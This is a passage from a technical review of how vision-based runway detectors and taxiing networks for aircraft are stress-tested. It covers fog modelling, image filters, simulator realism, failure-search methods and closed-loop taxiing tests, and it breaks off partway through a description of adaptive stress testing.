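A 20% error rate per image is not directly comparable with these numbers. At 70 metres per second, an approach through LARD 2.0's domain lasts about 80 seconds, or 800 images at ten a second. A detector could miss the runway in 160 scattered images without consequence, but 30 consecutive misses at the wrong moment could force the crew to abandon the landing. The tester therefore counts failures per approach, with a failure defined as something like "a lateral error above 10 metres for more than two seconds without a warning".

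Suppose a safety assessment classes undetected wrong guidance as hazardous and each flight lasts two hours. The permitted rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per landing. If an independent monitor misses one wrong position in 100, and the crew overlooks one in ten of those, the vision system may produce a wrong position in about one approach in 5,000. This holds only if the three failures are independent. Fog that degrades the detector's output can also hide the runway from the crew, and the vision system's error rate must then be far lower than one in 5,000.

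## Building out-of-distribution stress tests

Once the tester has a pass criterion and a set of unseen airports, they can start changing the images and measuring how much worse the detector gets. A goal such as "robust to bad weather" is too vague for this. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that anyone assessing robustness has to name both the aspect of performance that must stay stable and the changes it must withstand. They are writing about the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust without giving metrics or thresholds, but the advice also suits landing. The claim "The lateral error stays below 10 metres at visibilities down to 5 kilometres" names both, and a test can disprove it.

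### Changes of appearance and changes of content

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of shift, and Dario and colleagues apply the distinction to runway images. A covariate shift changes how a scene looks but not what it contains, as when the weather, light or camera changes. A semantic shift changes the content, for example by adding a new kind of object or putting familiar objects in an unusual arrangement. Low sun over the threshold is a covariate shift, and a mower parked on the runway is a semantic shift.

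When a test changes only the appearance of a scene, the runway corners stay where they were and the tester can reuse the old label, but when the content changes, somebody has to decide what the right answer is. For example, airport staff mark a closed runway with large painted crosses. The runway still has four corners, so a detector that locates them matches its training labels, but guidance towards that runway would be dangerous. The correct label depends on whether another part of the system checks for closures.

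Some conditions fall on both sides. Light snow on the grass changes the colours, while heavier snow removes content the detector needs by covering the threshold stripes and edges. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the summary report of the EU research project of that name, uses a finer scale with five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For a runway detector, these could be a dead row on the camera sensor, a change from day to night, an unfamiliar runway surface, cars on the runway, and an aircraft that taxis onto it during the approach. Single images cannot test the last, because the change unfolds over time.

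A plan for a landing system might look like this:

| Shift | What changes | Practical sources of images | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze and fog | Appearance, until the runway vanishes | Filters, simulators, real flights | Visibility in metres |
| Low sun, dusk | Appearance | Simulators, real flights | Sun's height and its angle to the runway |
| Blur and noise | Appearance | Filters | Smear in pixels; noise measured on the real camera |
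| Dead rows, dirty lens | Appearance | Filters, camera on a test bench | Rows lost; share of the lens covered |
| Unseen airports | Content | Satellite imagery, simulators, real flights | None; count the airports |
| Unfamiliar objects or markings | Content | Edited images, simulators | None; list the cases |

### Where the images come from

A filter is a program that changes the pixel values of an existing image. It takes little compute and leaves the image's label unchanged, but it cannot create a new scene.

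Satellite imagery covers almost any airport with real ground texture, but Bougacha and colleagues note that it offers no changing weather and little support for night scenes. Flight simulators let testers control weather and time of day and produce exact labels, but their surfaces and lighting look artificial to varying degrees.

Generative models can produce photorealistic images, but *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) rejects them for making training data because they need many real images and do not supply labels. When used for testing, a model that turns a clear photograph into a snowy one may also move a runway edge by a pixel or two, which matters a great deal at long range, so someone has to check that the original label still fits.

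Real flights provide the most convincing images, but also the fewest. Chigot and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, used photographs from an aircraft that landed at 27 US airports. Many images from each airport were nearly identical because they showed the same runway from neighbouring points on the approach. Flying in bad conditions to photograph them can also be dangerous.

A tester will usually need filters to sweep through many severities, simulators to vary weather and light, and a small set of real images to check whether the artificial ones can be trusted.

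### Setting the severity of fog

Fog shows why severity needs a physical unit. It scatters light out of the line of sight and adds its own brightness, and a standard formula describes both effects:

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the brightness a surface would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the surface, β is the density of the fog, and I is the brightness that reaches the camera. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With this definition, β is about 3/V and the share of contrast left at distance d is 0.05^(d/V).

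| Visibility | Contrast left at 500 m | At 1,000 m | At 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 86% | 74% | 41% |
| 5 km | 74% | 55% | 17% |
| 1.5 km | 37% | 14% | 0.25% |
| 800 m | 15% | 2.4% | 0.001% |

Suppose the white markings are 140 brightness levels above the asphalt in clear air, on a camera that records 256 levels. From 3 kilometres away in 5-kilometre visibility, the difference shrinks to 23 levels, which a detector may still be able to use. In 1.5-kilometre visibility it shrinks to about a third of one level, so the runway does not appear in the image. Weather observers use "fog" only for visibility below 1 kilometre. A camera therefore cannot find painted markings from 3 kilometres away in fog, and most "fog" tests of distant runways are tests of haze or mist.

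The tester can now choose levels that mean something to a pilot, such as 10 kilometres, 5 kilometres, and one value just beyond the limit of the ODD.

Many fog filters ignore distance. Dario and colleagues took theirs from a collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for testing image classifiers. Its standard fog filter lays a random cloud-like pattern over the whole picture and rescales the brightness. Real fog hides distant things first. Seen from 1,000 metres before a 3,000-metre runway in 5-kilometre visibility, the near end keeps 55% of its contrast and the far end 9%. Two of the four corners that the position calculation needs are at the far end, and a uniform filter makes them too easy to see relative to the near ones.

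This is easy to correct in synthetic images, because the tester knows the aircraft's position and attitude. On flat ground, the distance to the point shown in a pixel is the camera's height divided by the sine of the pixel's angle below the horizon. At a height of 157 metres and an angle of 3 degrees, that is 3,000 metres. The fog formula still assumes that fog is equally dense at every height, and it treats runway lights like painted markings, although lights remain visible from much further away.

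### Checking simulated fog against real fog

One way to check the simulated haze is to compare it with real photographs from hazy approaches. The tester measures the contrast between markings and asphalt at several known distances in the photographs and plots the logarithm of the contrast against distance. The points should lie near a straight line with slope −β, and the visibility calculated from that slope should agree with the airport's weather report for that time. The simulated images should pass the same check.

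A statistical check covers more of the picture. *PASS* (2026), which presents a simulator for developing precision-landing algorithms for very low visibility, describes the usual approach as comparing the distributions of real and synthetic images in a fixed feature space. In practice, the tester runs every image through the same pretrained network and keeps a list of numbers from one of its inner layers. One way to compare the two collections of lists is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

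MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are the feature lists of two real images, y and y′ are those of two simulated images, k measures how similar two lists are, and E is the average over all pairs. The result is close to zero if real images resemble simulated ones as much as they resemble each other.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between real and simulated images has no natural pass mark. A tester can set one by splitting the real images into two groups of airports and measuring the MMD between them, which shows how much real images differ among themselves. The real and simulated sets also need similar airports, distances and times of day, or the MMD will mostly measure differences in those conditions. A distant runway 30 pixels wide fills a tiny part of a 2,000-pixel-wide image, so a whole-image comparison could give a low MMD even if the simulated runway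 looked wrong. Comparing crops around the runway avoids this.

The most direct check of simulated haze is to run the detector on real and simulated images at the same visibility. If it fails on 25% of the simulated images and 40% of the real ones, the simulated haze is too easy for this detector, even if the MMD is small. This check needs real hazy images, but far fewer than a full test would.

### Combining conditions

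Conditions that do little harm separately can do much more when combined. For example, the markings are 140 levels brighter than the asphalt, and a camera's random noise might have a standard deviation of 2 levels in good light and 10 in poor light. The contrast is then 14 times the noise in clear air and poor light, and about 12 times the noise in good light with 5-kilometre visibility, seen from 3,000 metres. In poor light at the same visibility and distance, it is 2.3 times the noise, and a marking only a pixel or two wide is hard to pick out.

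Light passes through the fog and the lens before the sensor adds noise, so a test program should apply its filters in the same order. If it adds noise before fog, the fog filter fades the noise along with the runway, which makes the test too easy.

Five filters at three levels give 15 single conditions and 90 pairs that combine two different filters. With 2,212 test images, the pairs alone require about 199,000 filtered images, a modest workload for a small detector. Adding sun position, runway surface and distance makes automated search more practical than a full grid.

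### A runway detector under five filters

Dario and colleagues applied five filters at three levels to their 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 unseen runways, which produced 15 altered copies of the whole set. With a required IoU of 0.7, their YOLOv5-n detector got 20.2% of the unaltered images wrong. These are its error rates on the altered ones, with no monitor to reject bad images:

| Filter | Small | Medium | Large |
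|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

The lightest noise reduced performance more than the heaviest fog. The ranking depends on the level, since defocus blur was almost harmless at the small setting but the second-worst filter at the large one. These results suggest that a developer look at noise and focus before haze, for example by adding noisy images to the training set or choosing a camera that performs better in low light.

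The table is not a forecast, because the severity levels of different filters have no common unit, and "large" noise may be much rarer in flight than "large" fog. In the version of the Hendrycks and Dietterich filters made for ordinary photographs, even the mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 8% of the full brightness range, or about 20 levels out of 255. If Dario and colleagues used similar settings, a healthy camera in daylight would never come close to their worst case. They describe such corruptions as relatively rare in practice.

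An in-service error rate also depends on how often each condition occurs:

error rate = Σ (share of images in condition c) × (error rate in condition c)

If 5% of images in service had haze like the medium fog filter, the haze would add 5.9 points of error on those images, or about 0.3 points overall. If 0.1% had noise like the large noise filter, the noise would add 61.4 points on those images, or about 0.06 points overall. The fog filter, which looks nearly harmless in the table, would then cause about five times as many extra errors as the noise filter, which looks worst. A real estimate would need data on how often each condition occurs, and nobody has matched these filter levels to real conditions.

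The error count depends on the confidence threshold. Dario and colleagues accept a detection only if its score is above 0.695. If a filter lowers the score of a well-placed box from 0.75 to 0.65, the image counts as an error even though the detector still found the runway. A lower threshold might remove some of the errors but would allow more false alarms, so a test report should give the error rates at more than one threshold.

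The ODD in the same study allows only clear daylight without fog or rain, so the fog rows test the detector on images that the study itself defines as ODD violations and that the detector was not required to handle. Noise and poor focus are different, because a camera can develop either in clear weather.

### What the MLEAP project found

The full MLEAP report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), applies similar tests to a detector that finds dents in photographs of aircraft. Airbus Protect, LNE (a French testing laboratory) and Numalis (a software company) wrote it for EASA, and their conclusions do not bind the agency.

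The consortium tested a YOLOv5 model on 522 images and applied blur, motion blur, noise and brightness changes on scales from 0 to 9. Performance broke down on every scale for at least one of the two classes of dent. Under Gaussian blur, the score for one class fell sharply and then levelled off at around 30%, while the model was not robust at most levels for the other class. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. The consortium suspects that the weaker class had too few training examples or was harder to learn, and recommends more or better training data.

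The report recommends plotting performance against severity and, where performance is too low, asking an expert whether the images are still realistic. This keeps absurd images from counting against a model, but it also lets someone decide which failures count after seeing them. An expert on the development team has a reason to call images unrealistic when the model fails on them. It is safer to fix the severity limit beforehand, in units such as metres of visibility.

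In another of the consortium's experiments, a speech recogniser for air traffic control got about nine words in ten wrong before the stress test began, on recordings of speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents. Speeding up the recordings could hardly make it worse, so the curves showed little about its robustness to fast speech.

The consortium also tried formal proofs of stability. The proofs for the dent detector covered changes of about one brightness level per pixel in an area slightly larger than the dent. The method gave no meaningful result for larger changes. Haze changes pixels by dozens of levels, so these proofs cannot replace filter tests.

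Proofs worked better for faults that touch only a few pixels. The consortium studied a small classifier that recognises craters in 32-by-32-pixel images for a space lander. For half the images, it proved that a streak left on the sensor by radiation would not change the classification, whatever the brightness of the pixels along it. When every pixel could vary by two levels at once, the more precise of two methods could prove that the classification would stay the same for only 157 of 1,312 images. A dead sensor row is similar to such a streak, but a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel runway photograph has about a thousand times as many pixels as a crater image.

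Galibert and colleagues conclude that many software tools calculate performance statistics, but few help with the harder job of assembling the right test data. Most tools for formal proofs are still academic. The full report recommends statistical tests for robustness under EASA's Objective LM-13, with expert-designed scenarios for especially dangerous cases. EASA's report also warns that filter tests rely partly on chance, because a tester can try only a limited number of altered images.

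### How far synthetic images are from real ones

Chigot and colleagues trained the same type of detector on different sets of images and tested every version on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs of real scenes from eight airports that appeared in none of the training sets. The synthetic training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 12. Scores are average precision from 0 to 100, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

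| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, day only | 59.0 | not reported |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real day images plus the half-night synthetic set | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, the detector trained only on simulator images did as well as the one trained on real photographs. The synthetic set had ten times as many images, from 199 airports instead of 19, and its labels were more accurate. Both detectors had also started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Quantity and variety may have made up for the lack of realism, so the equal performance does not mean there is no gap between the two kinds of image.

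At night, the detector trained on real daytime photographs scored only 15, and training on synthetic night images raised the score to 43. Adding the real daytime photographs to the synthetic images made almost no difference. A training method that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways alike reached 43.8, a gain too small to mean much with 200 images from eight airports. The gap between 43 at night and 67 by day could come from unrealistic simulated lights or from night being harder. Telling which would require a detector trained on real night images, which Chigot and colleagues did not have.

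These results concern training, but a tester needs to know whether a detector's score on simulated night images predicts its score on real ones. Checking this requires running one frozen detector on two matched test sets, one real and one simulated.

Bougacha and colleagues compared image sources and found that their detector trained on X-Plane images, unlike that of Chigot and colleagues, transferred badly to all the other sources. The two studies used different detectors, airports and scores, so their results do not contradict each other. But they do suggest that the gap between two renderers is a poor guide to the gap between either one and reality. Bougacha and colleagues also found that detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps did fairly well on each other's images, as both sources drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Of their detectors trained on a single source, the one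 trained on Google Earth, which adds 3D buildings, transferred best.

A good stress test changes one thing at a time. Ducoffe and colleagues set separate tasks for LARD: one tests synthetic images of unseen runways, and another tests real footage of the same runways the detector saw in synthetic form. A drop in performance on the first task points to the new runways, and a drop on the second points to the image source. But the second task also changes the image format, since most of the real frames are 16:9 (1,920 by 1,080 or 3,840 by 2,160 pixels) and the synthetic ones are nearly square. The real footage also comes from YouTube, according to Chigot and colleagues, so video compression may account for part of any drop.

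### Mistakes that spoil a stress test

Developers often add altered copies of images to the training set, which usually makes a detector more robust. But a detector trained with a particular fog filter may have learned that filter's cloud pattern, so a good score on a stress test that uses the same filter is weak evidence that it can handle real fog. Many training programs also vary brightness or colour by default, so the tester has to check the training settings as well as the list of images. The remedy is to reserve at least one version of each condition for testing, such as simulator fog if the training used filtered fog.

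EASA's report describes the related mistake of creating the altered copies before splitting the data. A hazy copy of a photograph can then end up in the test set while the original is in the training set.

Severity scales without physical units cause trouble as soon as anyone has to interpret them. In the MLEAP tests, each step on the motion-blur scale adds 10 pixels of smear. For a landing camera, the smear from rotation can be calculated:

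smear in pixels = focal length in pixels × rotation rate × exposure time

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an exposure of a hundredth of a second and an aircraft pitching at 5 degrees (0.087 radians) a second, the smear is less than 2 pixels. Even the first step of the MLEAP scale would require a rotation of nearly 30 degrees a second, far faster than in a normal approach. The scale may suit hand-held photographs of dents, but failing its first step would not show that a landing detector fails in conditions a pilot would recognise.

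Image size can change a test's severity without the tester noticing. Detectors usually shrink the camera image before processing it. Shrinking it to a quarter of its width by averaging pixels also cuts random noise to a quarter, so at the same setting, noise added after shrinking is four times as strong as noise added before. Test reports should state the image resolution at which each filter was applied.

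Some shifts leave the correct answer unclear. Chigot and colleagues labeled their real photographs automatically from GPS positions, so a runway hidden by cloud can still have a box around it, and a detector that correctly reports nothing is scored as missing it. Under heavy blur, even a careful person might place a 30-pixel-wide box 6 pixels too far to one side, which lowers its IoU to 0.67, below the 0.7 threshold.

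Before the test, testers can sort the images into those where the detector must find the runway, those where it may report nothing, and those where it must not report a runway. For fog, they can use the contrast formula to sort the images objectively. For example, they could put any image in which the markings differ from the asphalt by less than three brightness levels into the "may report nothing" group.

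### What filtered images are good for

Despite these problems, filters are useful because they keep the scene the same. If a detector does worse on real foggy approaches than on clear ones, the cause might be the fog, the airports, the season or the camera. If it does worse on a filtered copy of the same image, the filter is the only possible cause. In the tests by Dario and colleagues, the model got about 447 of the 2,212 unaltered images wrong, and about 648 wrong in the heaviest simulated fog. So at least 201 images went from right to wrong, and an engineer can open each pair and look at what the filter did to the runway.

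Filters are also quite realistic for some shifts. Noise, dead rows and poor focus arise inside the camera, and a program can reproduce them closely if testers first measure the real camera. Testers can apply these filters to real flight photographs too, which preserves the original ground, light and lens effects.

Synthetic images also allow testing in small steps. A tester can lower the visibility 100 metres at a time to find where errors start to climb, which would be impractical in flight tests. The tester can also reuse the same images after each retraining and after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, so that any change in the error rate comes from the model and not from the weather.

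## Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Filter tests use conditions chosen in advance, such as three strengths of fog, and miss any failure that occurs only between those conditions. For example, a tester might check a runway detector at roll angles of 0, 5 and 10 degrees, each at three levels of contrast. A detector that fails only between 6 and 9 degrees of roll in low contrast would pass all nine tests. Using smaller steps soon requires too many tests. Steps of one degree from −15 to +15, with ten levels each of contrast, sun height and visibility, make 31,000 tests per image.

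The alternative is to give a program the ranges and let it look for failures.

### How a search works

The tester chooses which physical parameters to vary, a range for each, and a measure of how badly the system did, such as the position error in metres. The program then repeatedly picks parameter values, produces the altered image or simulated flight, runs the model and records the result. When the parameters are roll, contrast, time of day and cloud, a pilot can judge whether a failure could really happen. A search over individual pixel values would mostly find images that no weather produces.

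The simplest program picks values at random. If a share p of the range causes failure, the chance of hitting at least one failure in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the possible test conditions cause failure, 300 random tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.01% do, the same chance takes about 30,000 tries. The number of tries needed does not depend on the number of parameters, so random sampling still works with many parameters, provided the failing share is not tiny.

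Gradient search calculates which small change to the parameters would increase the error fastest, makes that change and repeats. It is efficient when the error rises steadily towards one peak. If the error climbs to 400 metres at 4 degrees of roll, falls, and then reaches 2,000 metres at 11 degrees, a search that starts at 2 degrees will probably stop at 4 degrees.

Global optimisation methods test across the whole range of conditions, then concentrate on the areas where the system performs poorly while still sampling the others. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

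### Rolling the image under a runway detector

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) of Airbus compared random, gradient and global search on a complete landing chain. They trained YOLOv8-Pose, a network that outputs a box and the four runway corners together, on LARD 2.0. Their software keeps the detection with the highest confidence, if that confidence exceeds 0.25, and passes its corners to a PnP solver, which estimates the aircraft's position. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true positions.

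Theau and Ducoffe varied roll by rotating the image, over ranges from ±2 to ±30 degrees, and in a second experiment also varied contrast. Rotation is a convenient test because a camera that rolls about its viewing axis does not change position, so the original position label remains valid. Rotating a square picture leaves empty corners, which they filled with mirrored scenery. This fills about 10% of the picture at 15 degrees and about 15% at 30 degrees. A close runway that reaches towards the edge could reappear in the mirrored part, so some of the failures may come from the mirroring.

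Gradient search requires every step in the processing chain to be differentiable, and the usual PnP software is not. Theau and Ducoffe therefore used a differentiable solver for the gradient search. On 1,000 unrotated images, the two solvers gave similar median errors, 201 metres for the usual solver and 238 metres for the differentiable one. Even with labelled corners instead of detected ones, the median error was about 70 metres.

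They then ran the three searches on 100 random images. Under roll alone, gradient search did no better than random sampling, and when contrast varied as well it did worse. The global method found the most failures at every roll range. With roll limited to ±10 degrees and contrast scaled by between 0.7 and 1.4, gradient search levelled off at a median error of about 500 metres, while the global method's median error exceeded 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image. For at least half the images, then, some moderate combination of roll and contrast put the estimated position a kilometre or more from the true one, or made the detector lose the runway.

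A tester who had used only the gradient search would have reported a much more robust system. Theau and Ducoffe attribute the gradient search's weaker results to the many local peaks in the error, and rule out the substitute solver as the cause because its median accuracy matched the original solver's. The matching median is weak evidence, because the substitute had some very large errors (58.6% of the distance on average, against a median of 6.8%) and a search for the worst case concentrates where such outliers occur. Their scoring may also have handicapped the gradient search, because it counts a missed runway as a fixed error of 5,000 metres, which leaves no slope to follow.

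### How the global method divides the range

The global method, GeoRobust, comes from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), which used it to search for the rotations and similar changes that most disrupt an image classifier. It builds on an older algorithm, DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". A small invented example with one parameter, where the rectangles are intervals, shows the steps.

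Take roll from −15 to +15 degrees. The program splits the range into three intervals and tests the middle of each:

| Interval | Angle tested | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| −15 to −5 | −10 | 300 m |
| −5 to 5 | 0 | 100 m |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 700 m |

The program next divides every interval that could contain the largest error under some assumed limit on how fast the error changes with angle. Among intervals of equal width, only the one with the largest measured error qualifies, so the program splits the interval from 5 to 15 degrees into thirds. It might then measure errors of 1,200 metres at 6.7 degrees, 700 at 10 and 400 at 13.3.

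Two intervals now qualify. The interval from 5 to 8.3 degrees has the largest error so far. The interval from −15 to −5 degrees is wide enough that the error could rise steeply somewhere inside it, and its middle has a larger error than the middle of the other wide interval. The program divides both and repeats the process, refining around the worst result while still testing the wide gaps. This search does not require knowing in advance how fast the error can change.

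### What the 80% reduction means

Theau and Ducoffe report that, when they varied roll alone within ±15 degrees, the search area enclosing the worst case shrank by over 80% within ten rounds. They did not measure this for roll and contrast together. The area counts only the intervals that currently qualify for division.

In the invented case, the qualifying intervals after the second round cover 13.3 of the 30 degrees, so the "remaining area" is 44%. This excludes the interval from −5 to 5, although the program has tested only one angle in it. One round later, it is the only wide interval left, and it qualifies again, so the algorithm returns to it. The excluded area therefore cannot be assumed safe.

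The example contradicts Theau and Ducoffe's further claim that the qualifying set always contains the worst case. An error of 1,500 metres at 3 degrees would fit every measurement above, with no jumps, and it lies in the interval that dropped out. The shrinking area can help an engineer decide where to look first or where to use a resource-intensive proof tool, but it should not appear in a safety case as evidence that 80% of the roll range is harmless.

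Under the convergence result, the search approaches the true worst case as the number of rounds grows without limit, provided the position error cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Theau and Ducoffe state that this requires the same detection to remain the top-ranked one throughout the range, the corners to move smoothly, and the PnP calculation to stay well behaved. Their scoring breaks the first condition, because the scored error jumps from perhaps 200 metres to 5,000 between one angle and the next when the runway vanishes. They also note that PnP can have trouble with points that all lie in one plane, as the four corners of a runway nearly always do.

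A search that keeps dividing the whole range would eventually find any failing band of angles, whether or not there is a jump. But the theorem does not limit how much worse the true worst case could be than the one found after 10 or 30 rounds. The original GeoRobust also estimates a bound on the worst case when the search stops, which would have been more informative than the shrinking area, but Theau and Ducoffe do not report one. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) computes proven bounds for rotated images that cover every angle in a range, but demonstrates them on standard sets of tiny images such as handwritten digits.

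### A kilometre is a strange pass mark

Theau and Ducoffe count an image as a failure when the position error exceeds 1,000 metres. This limit is strict at the far end of the approach and very loose near the runway. In LARD 2.0 images taken from 6 kilometres, misjudging the runway's width by a single pixel produces most of that error. From 1 kilometre, a 45-metre runway spans 40 pixels, and the detector would have to place the runway's corners only 20 pixels apart to reach the limit.

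It also doesn't account for direction, so a detector that marks a parallel runway 300 metres to the side passes easily. Because a missed runway is given a score of 5,000 metres, the failure rate doesn't separate missed runways from inaccurately located ones.

This matters for the study's most practical result, a profile of how much roll the system tolerates at each distance. Closer than about 2,600 metres, searching within roughly 15 degrees of roll was enough to find a failure for nearly every image. At medium and long range, the search needed about 30 degrees. Small corner errors can hardly produce a kilometre of error at close range, so most of the failures there are probably missed runways or gross mistakes. The training data may be the cause, because LARD 2.0's roll limits tighten towards the runway and so it contains few close-up images at steep bank angles.

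The profile includes a shaded zone of "guaranteed robustness" for cases where the search reached 45 degrees without finding a condition that made at least nine in ten images fail. Each distance band holds about 25 images, so 22 could fail within 45 degrees and the band would still be in that zone. For the other images, this search, like any other, can show only that it found no failure in the time it had.

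If a search within ±10 degrees makes the model fail on 60% of images, each of those images has at least one angle in that range that causes a failure. The 60% is not a failure rate in service, because the aircraft may rarely fly at those angles.

### Estimating a failure rate from a search

To estimate a failure rate from a search, the tester has to weight each failure by how often its conditions occur. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, did this for a prototype runway detector from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the glide angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance (0.1 to 4 nautical miles) in the X-Plane simulator, and counted a missed runway as a failure.

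The search program builds a fast statistical model that predicts, for every combination of angle and distance, how likely the detector is to fail and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round it picks three new points to simulate: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted border between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. It favours conditions that are likely in service for all three. After 333 rounds it had simulated 999 images, and the detector had missed the runway in 571 of them.

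The 57% says nothing about service, because the program was hunting for failures. For the real estimate, Moss and colleagues laid a fine grid over the two parameters and calculated:

failure probability = Σ p(x) · g(x) / Σ p(x)

Here p(x) is how likely condition x is on a real approach, and g(x) is 1 where the statistical model predicts failure and 0 elsewhere. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, so 999 approach images sampled at random from the same operating conditions would have included about six misses, too few to show where the failure regions lie.

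The estimated failure rate is only as good as p(x), as Moss and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed glide angles centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that assumption, a detector that fails only above 4.5 degrees would fail on 0.13% of approaches. If the true standard deviation is 0.75, it would fail on 2.3%, or 17 times as often. Recorded flight data would be a better basis for p(x) than an assumption. Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method was supplementing the FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft.

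### Why a large error can be harmless and a small one dangerous

Both studies are open-loop, meaning the program shows the detector an image, scores its output and then goes to the next image. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers the simulated aircraft, so an error in one frame changes the next camera image.

A simple taxiing controller shows why this matters. Once a second the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the controller removes a quarter of that estimated distance:

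new offset = offset − 0.25 × (offset + error)

In each of two runs, the aircraft starts exactly on the centreline and must stay within 1.5 metres of it. In the first run, the network's error is 4 metres in the first frame and zero afterwards. In the second, the error is 2 metres in the same direction in every frame.

| Second | Distance from centreline, one 4 m error | Distance from centreline, constant 2 m error |
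|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 0.88 m |
| 3 | 0.56 m | 1.16 m |
| 5 | 0.32 m | 1.53 m |
| 10 | 0.08 m | 1.89 m |

The single large error pushes the aircraft one metre off, and the following correct frames bring it back. The constant error pushes the aircraft over the limit in the fifth second and keeps it there, because the controller is steering accurately towards the wrong line. A per-frame error limit of 3 metres would have failed the network with the single large error and passed the one with the constant error.

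In simulations reported by Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, a taxiing network made large errors from some starting positions, but the aircraft still taxied safely. From other positions, the aircraft ended up off the runway even though the errors were small enough to pass a per-frame threshold. None of the thresholds tested separated the safe starting positions from the unsafe ones.

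Closed-loop tests take far longer than open-loop tests. A 30-second taxi run repeated 4,000 times takes 33 hours if the simulator runs in real time, whereas a detector can process 4,000 still images in minutes. Searching in open loop first and replaying only the bad images in closed loop would save time, but it would miss the failures that begin with small errors.

### Finding out why a taxiing network failed

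Most closed-loop work uses TaxiNet, a Boeing research prototype that guides taxiing aircraft using a camera on the right wing. Nobody intended to deploy it, so its failure rates do not describe any product.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's taxiing system with a toolkit called VerifAI. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In 30-second runs that started up to 8 metres away, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and then stay there. The toolkit varied the starting position along and across the runway, the heading, the cloud type, the rain and the time of day. Boeing supplied the network without revealing its training images, so the testers could not direct the search towards known gaps in them.

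Random runs were enough to find failures in TaxiNet. Over more than 4,000 of them, it met the requirement 55% of the time and left the runway altogether in 9%. Finding the causes was harder, and Fremont and colleagues did it by plotting the result against each parameter in turn. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. On clear afternoons, its performance rose and fell from hour to hour.

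The afternoon problem was puzzling because the light was good. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it, and that clouds hide it. They repeated the afternoon runs in the simulator with shadows switched off, which would be impossible in a flight test, and the swings disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading in the failed runs, every run met the requirement, which showed that the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

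They went on to retrain the network in several ways:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New training set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New training set, evenly spaced conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New training set, weighted towards the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random-conditions version, trained further with 20% more random images | 85% | not reported |
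| The same, but the extra images come from failures the search found | 82% | not reported |
| The same, but the extra images show the runway crossing | 73% | not reported |

The new training sets were no larger than the original one, so the gain came from variety. Feeding the failures back did not improve accuracy across the whole runway in this experiment. The network given extra pictures of the crossing became markedly worse overall, and the one weighted towards the crossing from the beginning improved there but lost accuracy on the rest of the runway. A developer who retrains on failures and then re-tests only those failures would miss these losses, so the whole search has to be run again on the new network.

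The 86% probably overstates performance as well. The retraining images came from the same runway and range of conditions as the tests, so the figure is weak evidence of performance at other airports.

### The most likely path off the taxiway

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained their own small taxiing network, which performed well in ordinary conditions. They then used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that would push the aircraft 10 metres from the centreline. Engineers first developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use there in searching for the most likely trajectories into a mid-air collision.

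The method treats the search as a game in which the program plays the environment. At every step it chooses a disturbance a, and tries to make this product as large as possible while still causing a failure:

p(a₁) · p(a₂) · … · p(aₜ)

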